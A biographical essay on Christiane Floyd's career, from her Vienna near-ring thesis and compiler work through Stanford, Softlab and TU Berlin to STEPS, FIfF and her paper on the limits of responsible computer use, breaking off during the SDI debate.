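# Christiane Floyd: from Vienna mathematics to software engineering in Berlin and Hamburg

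## Mathematics, compilers and industry: Vienna, Siemens, Stanford and Softlab, 1961 to 1977

Christiane Floyd, born Christiane Riedl in Vienna on 26 April 1943, is an Austrian computer scientist who has studied how people develop software and how it affects those who have to use it. She began studying mathematics at the University of Vienna in 1961 and received her doctorate there in 1966. She worked on a compiler at Siemens in Munich until 1968, then worked at Stanford University until 1973 and at the Munich software company Softlab until 1977. In 1978 she became professor of software engineering at the Technical University (TU) of Berlin. She is usually considered the first woman to hold a professorship in Informatik, as computer science is called at German-speaking universities. She moved to the University of Hamburg in 1991 and retired in 2008. Throughout her work, she has maintained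 that developers must build software with the people who use it and that nobody should equate people with machines. Both views originated in the jobs she held before Berlin.

### Near-rings in Vienna

Mathematics was her subject more than her ambition. As she recalls in TU Wien Informatics' *The Wanderer*, a portrait by the computer science faculty of Vienna's technical university, she never came to a clear decision about what to study, and philosophy fascinated her too. A woman in a mathematics lecture was at least no oddity in Vienna. Britta Schinzel and Hans-Jörg Kreowski, in FIfF's *Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2021* (2022), put women at about a third of Austria's mathematics students in the 1960s, when West German universities had only isolated cases. (FIfF is the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility. Floyd became its first chair in 1984 and received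 its medal in 2021.)

She wrote her thesis under the algebraist Wilfried Nöbauer. Its title is *Radikale für Fastmoduln, Fastringe und Kompositionsringe* ("Radicals for near-modules, near-rings and composition rings").

A ring is a set whose elements can be added, subtracted and multiplied under familiar rules, as whole numbers can. These rules include the distributive law on both sides, a(b + c) = ab + ac and (b + c)a = ba + ca. A near-ring requires the law on only one side. The standard example is the set of all functions from numbers to numbers, where adding two functions means adding their values, and multiplication is composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. Then (f + g)(h) = f(h) + g(h) always holds, by the definition of adding functions. But the law can fail on the other side. If f(x) = x² and g(x) = h(x) = x, then f(g + h) = (2x)² = 4x², while f(g)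 + f(h) = x² + x² = 2x².

A composition ring has ordinary multiplication as well as composition. Polynomials are an example, because they can be added, multiplied and substituted into one another. A near-module is a collection of things that the elements of a near-ring act on, roughly as functions act on numbers.

A radical consists of the elements that spoil an algebraic structure. Algebraists divide them out and study what remains. In arithmetic modulo 12, for example, 6 is not zero, but 6 × 6 = 36 leaves remainder zero. Only 0 and 6 have a power equal to zero. Treating numbers that differ by 6 as the same leaves arithmetic modulo 6, which has no such elements apart from zero. It splits into arithmetic modulo 2 and modulo 3. Near-rings are harder to handle because they are only required to satisfy half of the distributive law. Definitions of the radical that agree for rings can give different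 results for near-rings, so an algebraist has to choose one and prove that it works.

The subject of her thesis was far from software engineering. The thesis matters mostly because it shows that her later distrust of formal methods did not come from a fear of formalism.

### The compiler at Siemens

Floyd started programming in 1965, in a summer job at the Siemens Central Laboratory during an exchange year in Munich. She knew nothing about computers, but companies commonly hired novices. When she joined Siemens after her doctorate, the laboratory had just begun to develop an ALGOL 60 compiler for its 4004 mainframe. She told TU Wien Informatics that she did not know what a compiler was, did not know the language, and that at first only she and her boss worked on the project.

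ALGOL was a programming language that American and European mathematicians had defined in the late 1950s. The historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn (2011), in *From universal project to sunken culture*, treats it less as a language than as a research programme, around which computer science formed as a scientific community. A compiler translates a program from such a language into the elementary instructions that a particular machine carries out. Before it can translate anything, it has to establish what the programmer wrote. Take one line:

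`x := a + b * 2;`

To the machine this is a string of characters. Lexical analysis cuts the string into symbols: the name `x`, the assignment sign `:=`, the name `a`, a plus sign, the name `b`, a multiplication sign, the number 2 and a semicolon. Syntax analysis then checks whether the symbols, in this order, form a statement the language's grammar allows. They do, because a variable, an assignment sign and an expression make an assignment. Syntax analysis also determines how the symbols are grouped. Multiplication binds more tightly than addition, so the line means a + (b * 2), and the compiler must produce instructions that multiply first. If the programmer had typed `x := a + * 2;`, the syntax checker would have to reject the line, because a plus sign must be followed by something to add.

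A single line is easy to check, but the rules refer back to themselves. An expression may contain another expression in parentheses, and a block of statements may contain further blocks, to any depth, so a checker has to keep track of every expression and block that is still open. Usable methods for this were only a few years old. Donald Knuth, in *Robert W Floyd, In Memoriam*, calls a procedure that the American computer scientist Robert Floyd published in 1963 the first syntax-directed algorithm of practical importance, and credits Floyd's 1964 survey with bringing order to a chaos of approaches. Robert Floyd had also shown in 1962 that no grammar of the usual phrase-structure kind captures all of ALGOL 60, because a line can be grammatical and still use a variable that the program never declared.

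Floyd, then called Riedl, found this hard to learn. She spent many hours on the Revised Report, the official definition of ALGOL 60, edited by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who later became her second husband. For the techniques of analysis, she had source code by the American computer scientist David Gries. It had no comments, so she had to work out the reason for each instruction herself. The syntax checker she built was used successfully for seven years. She left in 1968, and later told TU Wien Informatics with some satisfaction that nobody had ever replaced her code.

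### DENDRAL and the Stanford years

When she wanted to leave Siemens, her boss, Jan Witt, advised her to go to America if she was looking for real change. She went to Stanford as a research associate with Edward Feigenbaum, one of the leaders of the DENDRAL project.

DENDRAL was a program for working out the structure of organic molecules. Chemists put a sample into a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules and records the masses of the fragments, and then infer the structure from those masses. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for instance, both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, so chemists cannot tell them apart by total mass. But ethanol readily produces a fragment of mass 31, made of one carbon, one oxygen and three hydrogens, so a strong signal at 31 points to ethanol. With larger molecules, the number of possible arrangements grows so fast that a program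 cannot sensibly try them all. In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum described the program as an attempt to extend artificial intelligence to this kind of scientific inference.

To solve this, the group got chemists to express their rules about which structures are reasonable in a form that the program could use (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969, *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*). Programs that rely on specialist knowledge of this sort, rather than on a general method of reasoning, became known as expert systems. TU Wien Informatics calls DENDRAL the first one. Its makers claim more narrowly that it was the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993, *DENDRAL*).

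Sources disagree about how long Floyd worked on DENDRAL. FIfF says she worked on it from 1968 to 1973, her whole time at Stanford. TU Wien Informatics quotes her as saying she spent "two months" with the research group at the artificial intelligence laboratory, and says she then left AI and returned to compilers. Documents written at Stanford at the time support the shorter stay.

In June 1969 McCarthy and colleagues applied for a further eighteen months of funding and listed their current research staff by project. Riedl does not appear under DENDRAL, vision, speech, theorem proving or any other heading. Her absence from one list is weak evidence, but a survey from October 1970, *Research in the Computer Science Department and Selected Other Research in Computing* (Forsythe and Miller, 1970), is stronger. It places "Miss Riedl" at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), outside the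 AI staff, as general coordinator of a group designing a programming language.

Floyd could have worked on DENDRAL while holding a post at SLAC. Feigenbaum's papers include a manuscript file, *DENDRAL Project* (1969), on the project's collaboration with SLAC's computer group, and that collaboration may be how she came to move. But the language she coordinated had nothing to do with chemistry. FIfF probably gives the dates of her Stanford employment and attaches the project that brought her there to all five years. It is less certain when she stopped working on DENDRAL, since the two months may cover only her stay with the laboratory group and not everything she did for Feigenbaum. The latest plausible date seems to be mid-1969.

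She says those two months, when she was 25, shaped her for life. The laboratory had robots that coordinated a camera with a mechanical arm, computer-synthesised music, an early self-driving vehicle and the conversation program Eliza. According to a Jio Institute timeline of Stanford computer science, by 1967 the student Bill Wichman had got a computer to recognise coloured blocks on a table and stack them with the arm. McCarthy and colleagues now wanted it to build "castles" from blocks by 1971, given only a description or a few views of the finished castle.

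The vehicle posed a different problem, because most of what a camera sees from a road is irrelevant. A program that lists every leaf on a tree will never get round to steering. Their plan was to divide the picture into regions in the way that makes a certain cost as small as possible:

c = Σ [a × perimeter + b × area × inhomogeneity + 1]

The sum runs over all regions, and inhomogeneity measures how much the brightness varies within a region. Long boundaries and regions with mixed contents both increase the formula's value, and the best division minimizes it. If b is small, that division puts a whole tree in one region with the patches of sky between its branches. If b is larger, the best division has a longer boundary between tree and sky, but only a very large b would separate every leaf.

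McCarthy and colleagues wrote that the ultimate goal was to make a computer "perceive, understand and act in ways now only possible for humans". They added that fundamental discoveries were still missing and that no one could say how long it would take. Floyd admired the work, then and later, but objected to the claim, which only some of the researchers made, that human beings are machines with the same abilities one could give a computer.

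She went on to coordinate MPL, the Mathematical Programming Language, a project under George Dantzig. "Programming" here has the older sense of finding the best plan under given constraints, such as a pattern of growth for an industry or a developing country. The computer codes for such problems could exceed a hundred thousand instructions, and researchers found them so expensive to write and so hard to change that they tested few of the many methods they had proposed. MPL was to stay as close as possible to the matrix and set notation of ordinary mathematics, so that a mathematician could read and alter an algorithm. Everyone in the drafting group except Riedl was a graduate student. The group wrote the grammar in Backus–Naur form, the notation of the ALGOL report she had studied at Siemens. Forsythe and Miller list the draft's probable reviewers, including David Gries, whose code Riedl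 had learned from, and Robert Floyd, whom she married in 1970.

MPL's designers made blocks the main way of limiting where a name is valid because users asked for that. They tested a first translator in a seminar on optimisation, where many students found the language easier and less tricky than FORTRAN or ALGOL. They also planned a separate manual, because an applied mathematician without training in computer science would understand little of the formal specification. Riedl presented the language to industry in 1970. This attention to users is weak evidence of an early form of participatory design, because MPL's users were mathematicians and engineers, much like its designers, and already knew what they wanted to compute.

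Her return to "compiler projects", as she describes it, fits this work, because someone has to define a language exactly before anyone can write a compiler for it. Eventually she taught Introduction to Programming on the Stanford campus. She also came to know many leading computer scientists, sometimes as a professor's wife. In her speech on receiving the FIfF medal, she said that this was how Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of Eliza and later a close friend, first met her at Stanford. She had a son in 1971. During her divorce from Robert Floyd, she decided to raise the boy in Europe, knowing what she was giving up in California, and in 1973 she was back in Munich.

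### Softlab, Maestro I and the case for top-down design

According to the University of Hamburg, writing on her retirement, Floyd worked at Softlab on developing methods and training people in structured programming. She spent much of her later career describing the limits of the methods she taught there.

Her part in the company's programming environment, Maestro I, is less clear. A programming environment is a single set of tools for writing, correcting and storing programs at a screen and keyboard. FIfF credits her with a major share in developing Maestro and calls it the first environment of its kind in the world. The European Society for Socially Embedded Technologies (EUSSET), in its award text *2011*, makes the same claim for the system but says only that she presented it at the Siemens trade fair in 1975, not that she helped develop it.

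FIfF and EUSSET were both writing in praise of a prizewinner, and neither was careful with dates. FIfF spread her DENDRAL work over five years, and EUSSET places her at Stanford in 1968, when the Siemens compiler was still in progress. Neither names a component of Maestro that she designed. The University of Hamburg and TU Wien Informatics both omit Maestro from their accounts of her Softlab years, although she spoke to TU Wien Informatics about those years at length. The 1975 presentation is specific enough to accept. As head of method development, she may well have influenced how the system supported programmers, but the claim that she was one of its principal developers depends on FIfF's statement.

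There was a strong case for the methods she taught. Knuth recalls that until the 1960s, programmers ran their code and patched the errors they found until no more turned up, then feared that it would fail the next day. Robert Floyd showed that they could instead prove a program correct. Suppose a program uses repeated subtraction to divide X by Y. It starts with a remainder R equal to X and a quotient Q equal to zero. As long as R is at least as large as Y, it subtracts Y from R and adds 1 to Q. The equation X = R + QY is true at the start, and each step preserves it, because (R − Y) + (Q + 1)Y equals R + QY. When the program stops, R is smaller than Y, so Q must be the quotient and R the remainder. Testing could show this only for the numbers somebody tried.

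Nobody can reason this way about a program that jumps freely from one place to another. Structured programming therefore builds programs from a few orderly forms, such as sequences, choices and loops, and top-down design extends the same discipline to planning whole systems. The designer states what the system must do, divides it into smaller tasks, specifies exactly what each must deliver, and divides again until the pieces are small enough to program. "Pay the employees" becomes "for each employee, read the hours, compute the pay, print the slip", and computing the pay breaks down further into rates, overtime and tax. The designer can check the parts against the whole at every level. Several people can work at once without getting in one another's way, and they can find mistakes on paper, where they are easy to correct.

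For managers, the phase model went naturally with this approach to programming. It splits development into fixed steps (requirements, specification, design, coding, testing) and finishes each before the next begins. In 1974 Knuth wrote of a "current revolution in programming methodology" and credited it to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. His description fit the mood of the time, and the approach is hard to fault for problems like division.

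However, everything in it depends on the statement at the top. If that statement is wrong, the system will be useless even if each level agrees with the one above. Floyd met such a case at Softlab, in a project to automate a large company's data centre. She joined late, when the team was under great pressure to finish. She told TU Wien Informatics that she discovered no one on the team had thought about how the system would work in the field, who would use it or for what. She persuaded her boss, Peter Schnupp, that they were heading for disaster. She did not know how data centres worked either, so she built a model of this one from the company's needs, anticipating the work processes and the people involved. The team revised the project based on her model. Floyd and a colleague, Rita Nagel, carried out the last stage by themselves, and the system went into successful operation.

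Floyd is the only source for this story, and she told it decades later, but its details are believable. It doesn't reflect very badly on her colleagues, since teams under a deadline tend to work on what is in the specification. For one Softlab project, she tested software at night and on weekends in the computing centre of a coal works in Saarbrücken, while she was a single mother with a small child at home in Munich.

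Floyd concluded from these years that "a top-down approach can never be the answer" and that developers have to keep communicating with users. An advocate of structured methods could fairly reply that the phase model begins with requirements, which include who will use a system and for what, so a team that skips this phase has not followed the method. Floyd's rescue of the project supports this reply, since she worked out the requirements late and had the others revise the design to fit.

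Her answer rests on a change in who the users were. In the early years, programmers used their own systems, or other experts did, so designers could mostly rely on their own sense of what users needed. During the 1970s, interactive systems spread through companies and other organisations, and people with no knowledge of programming began using them. Programmers also became users of interactive systems and began to notice how awkward software could be. In her view, neither developers nor users in this situation can know from the start whether a system will work in practice, so no requirements document can be complete, however carefully it is written. Developers have to give people a running version and learn from what happens, which is the idea of prototyping.

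The data-centre project supports only a much weaker claim. By her own account, one good model of the users' work was enough to fix the system, and she mentions no prototype.

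## The chair at TU Berlin and the dispute over how to build software, 1978 to 1991

When Floyd took over the software engineering group at TU Berlin in 1978, she had plenty of practical experience but no theory of how people develop software, while the people she joined believed they had one.

### Was she the first?

Sources agree on the year but differ on whether Floyd was the first woman professor of Informatik in Germany or in the whole German-speaking area. When she retired, the University of Hamburg called her the first in Germany in its headline and the first in the German-speaking area in its text. TU Wien Informatics' *Die Informatik muss sich von innen heraus ändern* (2017), a notice about a newspaper interview, makes the claim only for Germany. FIfF and Nagel's *Klaus-Tschira-Medal for Christiane Floyd* (2020) make it for the whole German-speaking area. The two versions are compatible,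 but the larger claim needs more checking because it also covers Austria, Switzerland and East Germany.

Only the FIfF account, by Schinzel and Kreowski, suggests that anyone counted the women professors of Informatik. They write that the first two were Austrians and the third was a Swiss woman in Geneva. They also give the best reason to doubt that Floyd was first, which is that women made up about half or more of mathematics in East Germany until 1988, and most people who moved into Informatik came from mathematics. It is therefore quite possible that an East German woman became a professor earlier, perhaps in a department with another name, though none of these accounts names one or mentions a search for one. The claim that Floyd was the first in West Germany is well supported. She was probably also the first in all the German-speaking countries, but the institutions that make this claim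 either employed her or were honouring her.

Floyd told *Die Zeit* that she would have been worth neither more nor less if she had been the second woman instead of the first. She told TU Wien Informatics that being the only woman had the advantage of keeping her out of the men's pecking order, but that others watched her constantly.

### The case for a formal specification

Her new research unit had a strict phase model and a formal specification language, and was very proud of both, with good reason. According to Ehrig and Mahr in *A Decade of TAPSOFT*, it was already clear in the late 1960s that nobody could produce software predictably, or with the kind of guarantee customers expect with a car. A large program has to be divided among several teams, and their parts have to fit together even if the teams have hardly spoken.

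Algebraic specification, which Hartmut Ehrig's group at TU Berlin took up in the late 1970s, tackles this with equations. Take a stack, a pile of items that can only grow or shrink at the top. Let push(s, x) be the stack s with x placed on it, top(s) the uppermost item, and pop(s) what is left after removing that item. Two equations cover almost everything:

top(push(s, x)) = x

pop(push(s, x)) = s

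Anyone can now work out that top(pop(push(push(s, 3), 5))) is top(push(s, 3)), which is 3, without knowing how the computer stores the items. One team can program the stack while another writes code that uses it. The empty stack, which has no top, needs rules of its own. A common way of reading such equations adds two conditions. Every stack must come from the named operations ("no junk"), and two expressions mean the same stack only if that follows from the equations ("no confusion"). The equations then determine how a stack behaves, and a programmer can prove that a piece of code obeys them. The phase model keeps the specification fixed during coding so that the teams can rely on it.

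Industrial experience later gave the argument some weight. Hall (1990), writing from the software company Praxis, conceded that there was little published evidence for either side. In a later paper, Hall put one Praxis system at 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code, about 26 times lower than the 1.05 for organisations at the top level of a widely used scale of development discipline. This was one company's figure for one system, not a controlled comparison, and a program with few defects may still fail to do what its users need.

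### The text formatter

In their first year, Floyd and her assistants taught a two-semester project course. Groups of students had to specify, develop and integrate a text formatter, a program that takes typed text with layout commands and arranges it into lines and pages. Floyd first tried to follow the unit's method. After one semester, her students told her they would not produce the formal specification.

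She reorganised the work. The group discussed the design and made decisions together. It planned to build the program in four stages and set up a test group so that integration could start early. It also specified the interfaces between the parts in the programming language Pascal. An interface between the part that reads words and the part that fills lines might, for instance, look like this:

`procedure AddWord(w: Word; var l: Line; var fits: Boolean);`

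A compiler will reject a call that passes a page where a line belongs, but it won't detect that one programmer counts the blank after a word as part of the word's width and another doesn't, a mismatch that makes some lines too long. The programmers find that out by talking to each other or by running their parts of the program together.

Floyd's group completed the second of its four stages. She told TU Wien Informatics that the other groups had an awful week trying and failing to join modules they had developed separately.

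This story is a good argument against leaving integration to the end, but it is poor evidence against formal specification. Her group changed its notation, its way of making decisions and its timetable at the same time, and any of the three could explain the result. Pascal interfaces are also formal, even if they leave much unspecified. The other groups were attempting a whole system, while hers stopped halfway through its plan. The only account is the teacher's, given some four decades later. A defender of the unit's method could add that a good specification ensures that modules fit together. In a 1984 experiment comparing prototyping with specifying, specifying produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate, while prototyping produced software that was easier to learn and use.

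### "Not scientific"

Critics said that her approach was "not scientific". She based it on her working experience, including the Softlab data-centre project, and had no theoretical foundation for it. She recalls that building one took a lot of time and strength. Peter Naur, then her husband, encouraged her to go against the mainstream. His support also carried intellectual weight because he had edited the ALGOL 60 report and clearly understood formal definitions.

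The critics were right that experience in a few projects is not a theory. But their own theory was about programs, and it did not show that projects using formal specifications went better than others, which was Floyd's question.

As part of her answer, Floyd defined prototyping more precisely, separating three uses of it in her 1984 paper "A Systematic Look at Prototyping". Exploratory prototyping helps when developers know little about the work and users know little about what computers can do, because a rough version gives both something to discuss. Experimental prototyping tests a proposed solution before anyone builds it on a large scale, for example by checking whether a search is fast enough for a clerk with a customer waiting. In evolutionary prototyping, the early version gradually becomes the system itself.

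*Information Systems*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes the same procedure. Developers choose which functions to include, build them only for evaluation, evaluate them with all relevant user groups according to a plan, and decide whether to throw the prototype away or keep it as a component. The evaluation plan matters most, because without one a prototype is just an unfinished program. In *Prototyping Concepts*, which cites Floyd's paper, Lichter (1995) observes that the technical differences between prototypes and finished systems were gradually disappearing. This made it harder to decide whether to keep a prototype.

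### TAPSOFT, 1985

Floyd and Ehrig were friends, though they disagreed about almost everything in software development. They ran a joint seminar on formal methods, in which each side struggled even to understand the other's terms. The seminar led to TAPSOFT, the International Joint Conference on Theory and Practice of Software Development, held in Berlin from 25 to 29 March 1985. More than 400 people attended, and Floyd was one of the four editors of the proceedings. The speakers included Naur, John Backus, who had led the development of FORTRAN, and David Parnas, one of the founders of modular design.

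Floyd introduced the practical half of the conference with *On the Relevance of Formal Methods to Software Development*, in which she called herself a "moderate counter-formalist". She listed five benefits that advocates claimed for formal methods and responded to each.

| Claimed gain | Floyd's reply |
|---|---|
| Formalising early exposes errors and gaps in the requirements. | It does not reveal where the requirements differ from what people need. |
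| Developers can answer questions about the program before it exists. | They can answer mathematical questions, but not reliably how the functions will serve somebody's work. |
| Programmers can prove the program correct. | Proofs can contain errors too, and the specification itself comes from unreliable conversations. |
| Fixed rules can turn the specification into a program. | She knew of no case. Screen dialogue, data formats and efficiency need a design of their own. |
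| Some specifications can run, and so serve as prototypes. | A specification that runs is a program, and people still need one they can read. |

Two of these replies were weaker than the rest. A proof-checking program can examine every step of a formal proof, so people have to trust only the checker, not each new proof. By 1995 Ehrig and Mahr could name several such systems, although most needed an expert to guide them. They could also name compilers that translated restricted kinds of specification into Pascal.

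Her much better argument, which went back to her Softlab years, was that no proof can show that a specification suits the work it is meant for. But an advocate of formal methods can accept this and still want the proof, and Floyd herself saw uses for these methods. She found abstract data types, such as the stack, immensely valuable for thinking about design, and she wanted formal methods for well-defined problems such as coordinating concurrent processes. She had written a syntax checker and knew what stable requirements were like, and she thought compilers far better suited to formal methods than office systems.

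They still disagreed about timing. Floyd (1995) recalled in *Theory and Practice of Software Development* that the formalists of 1985 wanted a complete formal specification before programming began, while she wanted developers to formalise parts of a system when it helped them. This choice determines whether users can still change anything once they have seen the program.

The two organisers also remembered the conference differently. Ehrig and Mahr wrote that participants had a lively discussion about the relevance of formal methods. Floyd wrote that the planned discussion never happened and that members of each community talked mostly to each other. When she suggested on a panel that the field needed a theory of the human processes in software development, another speaker assumed that "theory" meant mathematics and rebuked her. She later explained this with the Norwegian sociologist Stein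 Bråten's idea of a model monopoly. In such a monopoly, only one side has a developed theory, so the other must express its concerns in that theory's terms, and every conversation further strengthens the stronger side.

Ehrig and Mahr partly agreed with her. They admitted that later TAPSOFT conferences had not brought researchers and practitioners together, and that hopes of applying formal methods directly and profitably in ordinary development had been too optimistic. Their main example was an information system for the German Heart Institute in Berlin. Most of its developers were mathematicians well trained in formal methods, but under pressure from the hospital and the funder they skipped the formal specification. They did use mathematical ideas in the design and a programming language with strict type rules. Floyd replied that this was the partial use of formal concepts she had recommended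 in 1985, and reasonably asked why nobody said that the critics had been right. Still, a team that omits a specification for lack of time has not shown that it would have been useless, and Ehrig and Mahr noted that formal methods were becoming more important in safety-critical systems.

### Product view, process view and STEPS

Five months after TAPSOFT, Floyd presented the foundation that her critics had missed at a conference in Aarhus, Denmark. She published it in 1987 as "Outline of a Paradigm Change in Software Engineering". In the product view, software is a set of programs and documents that stands on its own. The process view connects it with people's learning, work and communication in a world where their needs keep changing. Floyd said that every project needs both views, and that software engineering had treated the process view as outside its field. Bjorner's *On The Use of Formal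 Methods in Software Development*, from the same year, is an example. It proposes formal methods for every stage of development and assigns separate roles to theorists, programmers, software engineers and managers, but none to users.

The two views lead to different ideas of what an error is. In the product view, an error is a departure from the specification. Floyd preferred the example of Donald Knuth, who recorded his own errors while writing the text formatter TeX and sorted them into classes ranging from blunders to a "quest for quality". Many of them broke no specification but reflected what Knuth had learned, while working, about what the program should have been.

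STEPS turned the process view into a method. The name stands for "Softwaretechnik für Evolutionäre Partizipative Systementwicklung", or software engineering for evolutionary, participatory systems development. In *Menschengerechte Systemgestaltung*, Floyd (2001) dates the method from 1986. She developed it with her co-workers, in particular Fanny-Michaela Reisin and Reinhard Keil. Floyd, Reisin and Schmidt described it in 1989. Developers and users first agree on what the project is for. They design the system and the work around it together, and use prototypes to settle open questions. The developers then program a version while the users' organisation prepares for it. The users do their real work with that version, and afterwards both groups decide what to change in the next one.

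Suppose a small library wants to replace its card box. Librarians and developers agree that a loan consists of a reader, a book and a due date 28 days later, and that the program will send reminders for late books. When librarians try a prototype of the screen, they pick up the book before asking for the reader's name, so the developers reverse the order of entry. While the developers write the program, the library decides who will type in the old cards and what staff should do when the computer fails.

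Version one causes trouble with lecturers, who have always kept some books for a whole term. On the cards this took only a pencil note, and nobody thought to mention it. The program works as everyone agreed, so it sends the lecturers reminders, and when librarians cancel the loans to stop the reminders, it lists the missing books as available. For version two, the developers let librarians change the due date, with 28 days as the default. The long loans now appear on the screen, and students start asking for the books back. The library has to decide, as a matter of library policy, whether a lecturer's old privilege outweighs a student's request.

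As in the Softlab case, an advocate of the phase model could answer that better requirements work would have caught the problem, and that talking to users takes less work than building a version. Users also have to spend working time on design, and a customer will find it hard to agree a fixed price for a system that nobody has yet defined. Developers of railway signals cannot put a first version into use just to learn from it. Floyd answers only part of this. STEPS leaves room for formal methods, so developers can specify strictly where mistakes are dangerous. Her case rests mainly on experience, and it would take measurements to show how many surprises remain after good interviews.

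TU Wien Informatics describes STEPS as a precursor of agile methods, in which teams deliver working software in short cycles and adjust their plans with the customer. Nagel writes that Floyd explored agile working early on. STEPS does resemble agile methods, but agile teams often deal with one person who represents the customer, while Floyd wanted the people who would use the system to help redesign their own work. A line of descent from STEPS to agile methods is undocumented, and neither TU Wien Informatics nor Nagel names anyone who developed agile methods after reading her. Similar ideas also existed elsewhere, especially in Scandinavia, where Kristen Nygaard and others had studied software development as a social process.

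Direct influence is easy to find at Floyd's own university in Hamburg. In a doctoral thesis there, Tesfaye (2008) adapted STEPS into a method called Reflective Steps, which added activities that mattered in the local setting and that popular methods left out or only implied.

FIfF goes further and credits Floyd with preparing the way for the open-source movement, in which programmers publish their code for others to use and change. It gives no reason, and the claim is unconvincing, because open source works best when users can program and fix problems themselves, while Floyd was trying to help users who can't.

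### "Software Development and Reality Construction"

In January 1987, Floyd and Heinz Züllighoven were teaching a seminar in Berlin on evolutionary methods. While a student presented constructivist ideas, the two passed notes about holding a conference on what developers can know and how they come to know it. *Software Development and Reality Construction* (Floyd, Züllighoven and colleagues, 1992) tells the story in a prologue written as a stage play. Floyd and Züllighoven set up the conference with Reinhard Budde and Reinhard Keil-Slawik (later Reinhard Keil).

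Floyd spent six months of 1988 in California as a visiting scholar at Stanford and Berkeley. There she got to know Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born cyberneticist who became a kind of mentor to her. He held that people construct their picture of the world through what they do and say, and he encouraged her to let the conference organise itself through dialogue. Meanwhile, in Germany, the guest list kept changing, funding was uncertain, and Züllighoven told her by telephone that he and Budde were thinking of giving up. She concluded that a self-organising project still needs people to organise it. The conference took place at Schloß Eringerfeld that September, and Knuth and Nygaard were among the contributors to the book.

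The title can be read as a modest claim or a very large one. The modest claim is that developers who define a "loan" also help decide what librarians will be able to treat as one, which is plainly true of the library above. The larger claim is that reality in general is constructed. STEPS doesn't depend on it, because a developer who believes that lecturers' privileges existed before anyone noticed them has just as much reason to try out a first version. In 1995, when Floyd wanted to persuade formalists, she left the philosophical schools out of her argument.

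Floyd was grateful to TU Berlin for letting her go her own way, which she doubted other universities would have done. But in the years after TAPSOFT, she wrote, the department moved so strongly towards formal methods that it had no room for other views. The argument had come to be about courses, posts and research money. She blamed no individual and remained friends with Ehrig, but she no longer wanted to continue the debate there. In 1991 she accepted a chair in Hamburg, a move she described as "professional emancipation".

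## The limits of computer use and the critique of AI, 1980 to 2023

While Floyd argued with the formalists about how to build programs, she also asked which programs people should not use at all. Her most important ally on that question was Joseph Weizenbaum, who came to TU Berlin as a visiting professor in 1979/80.

### Weizenbaum in Berlin

Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923. His Jewish family emigrated to the United States in 1935, and he became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 he published Eliza, the conversation program that Floyd saw at Stanford. It searched a user's sentence for keywords and rearranged it by fixed rules, so that "I am unhappy" might come back as "How long have you been unhappy?" The best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. People told it their secrets, and some practising therapists thought a better version could automate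 their work. This shocked Weizenbaum. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that a human being is not a machine, and that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them.

Floyd read this book only in the early 1980s and did not get her own view from it. She described her friendship with Joseph Weizenbaum in a speech when the University of Hamburg gave him an honorary doctorate. The speech is printed in Oberquelle's *Ehrendoktor Joseph Weizenbaum* (2003). Someone at Stanford had drawn her attention to him in 1972 because she was already interested in how people and machines differ. She heard him give a talk that later became his chapter on hackers. She looked discreetly around the hall, because the people he was describing all seemed to be sitting there, but nobody took offence.

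He influenced her research mainly through a seminar on transparent systems that he taught in Berlin in 1980, when hardly anyone else was interested in the subject. Reinhard Keil, who had been working on compilers, attended the seminar and moved to Floyd's group after finding that they both wanted to make responsibility part of Informatik.

### The founding of FIfF

FIfF calls Floyd an initiator of its founding and a driving force behind it. Her own account, in her medal speech printed in *FIfF-Kommunikation* (2022), is more modest and easier to believe. Groups from the peace movement had prepared the founding all over West Germany, and she knew little about it. She was living alone in Berlin with two small children and had no time to be an activist. Her closest co-workers, Keil and Fanny-Michaela Reisin, were active in the movement and told her about the plan. She said she would gladly join,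 but they told her they needed her as chair.

About 250 computer scientists met in Bonn in autumn 1984, according to *FIfF-Kommunikation* (2004). Weizenbaum gave a rousing speech and became honorary chair. The members elected Floyd as planned, although she and nearly everyone there were strangers to each other. She led the organisation until 1987 (FIfF, 2021).

Floyd had more influence on FIfF's direction than on its founding. The organisers wanted to call it a forum of computer scientists for peace, and she proposed adding "and social responsibility". She also wanted FIfF to work within Informatik instead of against it, to stay independent of any ideology, and not to become a forum for anti-Americanism. Its American counterpart, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), began in 1981 out of concern about nuclear destruction. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*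 (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes CPSR's early arguments as primarily technical. Floyd put the two organisations in touch during a research stay at Stanford, but knew of no joint work that came of it.

She thinks the members accepted her longer name mainly because the West German census of 1983 had made data protection highly contentious. Many citizens filed constitutional complaints against the census, and the Federal Constitutional Court stopped it. A report that Floyd was among them is unconfirmed and best treated as doubtful unless a court record names her. In her speech she mentions the census only to explain the name. FIfF doesn't mention a lawsuit either in its speech praising her social commitment. That would be an odd omission if she had filed a successful complaint, since the speech even lists summer courses where she taught.

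### Three limits

After the founding meeting, Floyd wrote a ten-page position paper for FIfF's first newsletter. The journal of the German computer society then printed her *Wo sind die Grenzen des verantwortbaren Computereinsatzes?* (1985) ("Where are the limits of the responsible use of computers?"). She was pleased because its publication there made its position legitimate within the field. The paper sets three limits.

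Her first limit, a professional one, is that people should not use computers where doing so depends on misplaced trust in what programs can do. An example is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan announced in 1983. Its computers were to detect incoming nuclear missiles and have them destroyed without human intervention. Nobody could have tested it under real conditions before a nuclear war.

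Critics also disagreed about what kind of objection experts should make to SDI. FIfF's Berlin group held a panel on responsibility during the TAPSOFT conference in 1985, and about 200 people joined the discussion. David Parnas, then a consultant to the US Navy, insisted from the audience that scientists should offer professional, not political, criticism. Others asked why he did not resign from the Navy. He answered, "I can only do that once." A few weeks later he publicly refused to work on SDI, explained on technical grounds why its software could not succeed, and gave up his Navy post.

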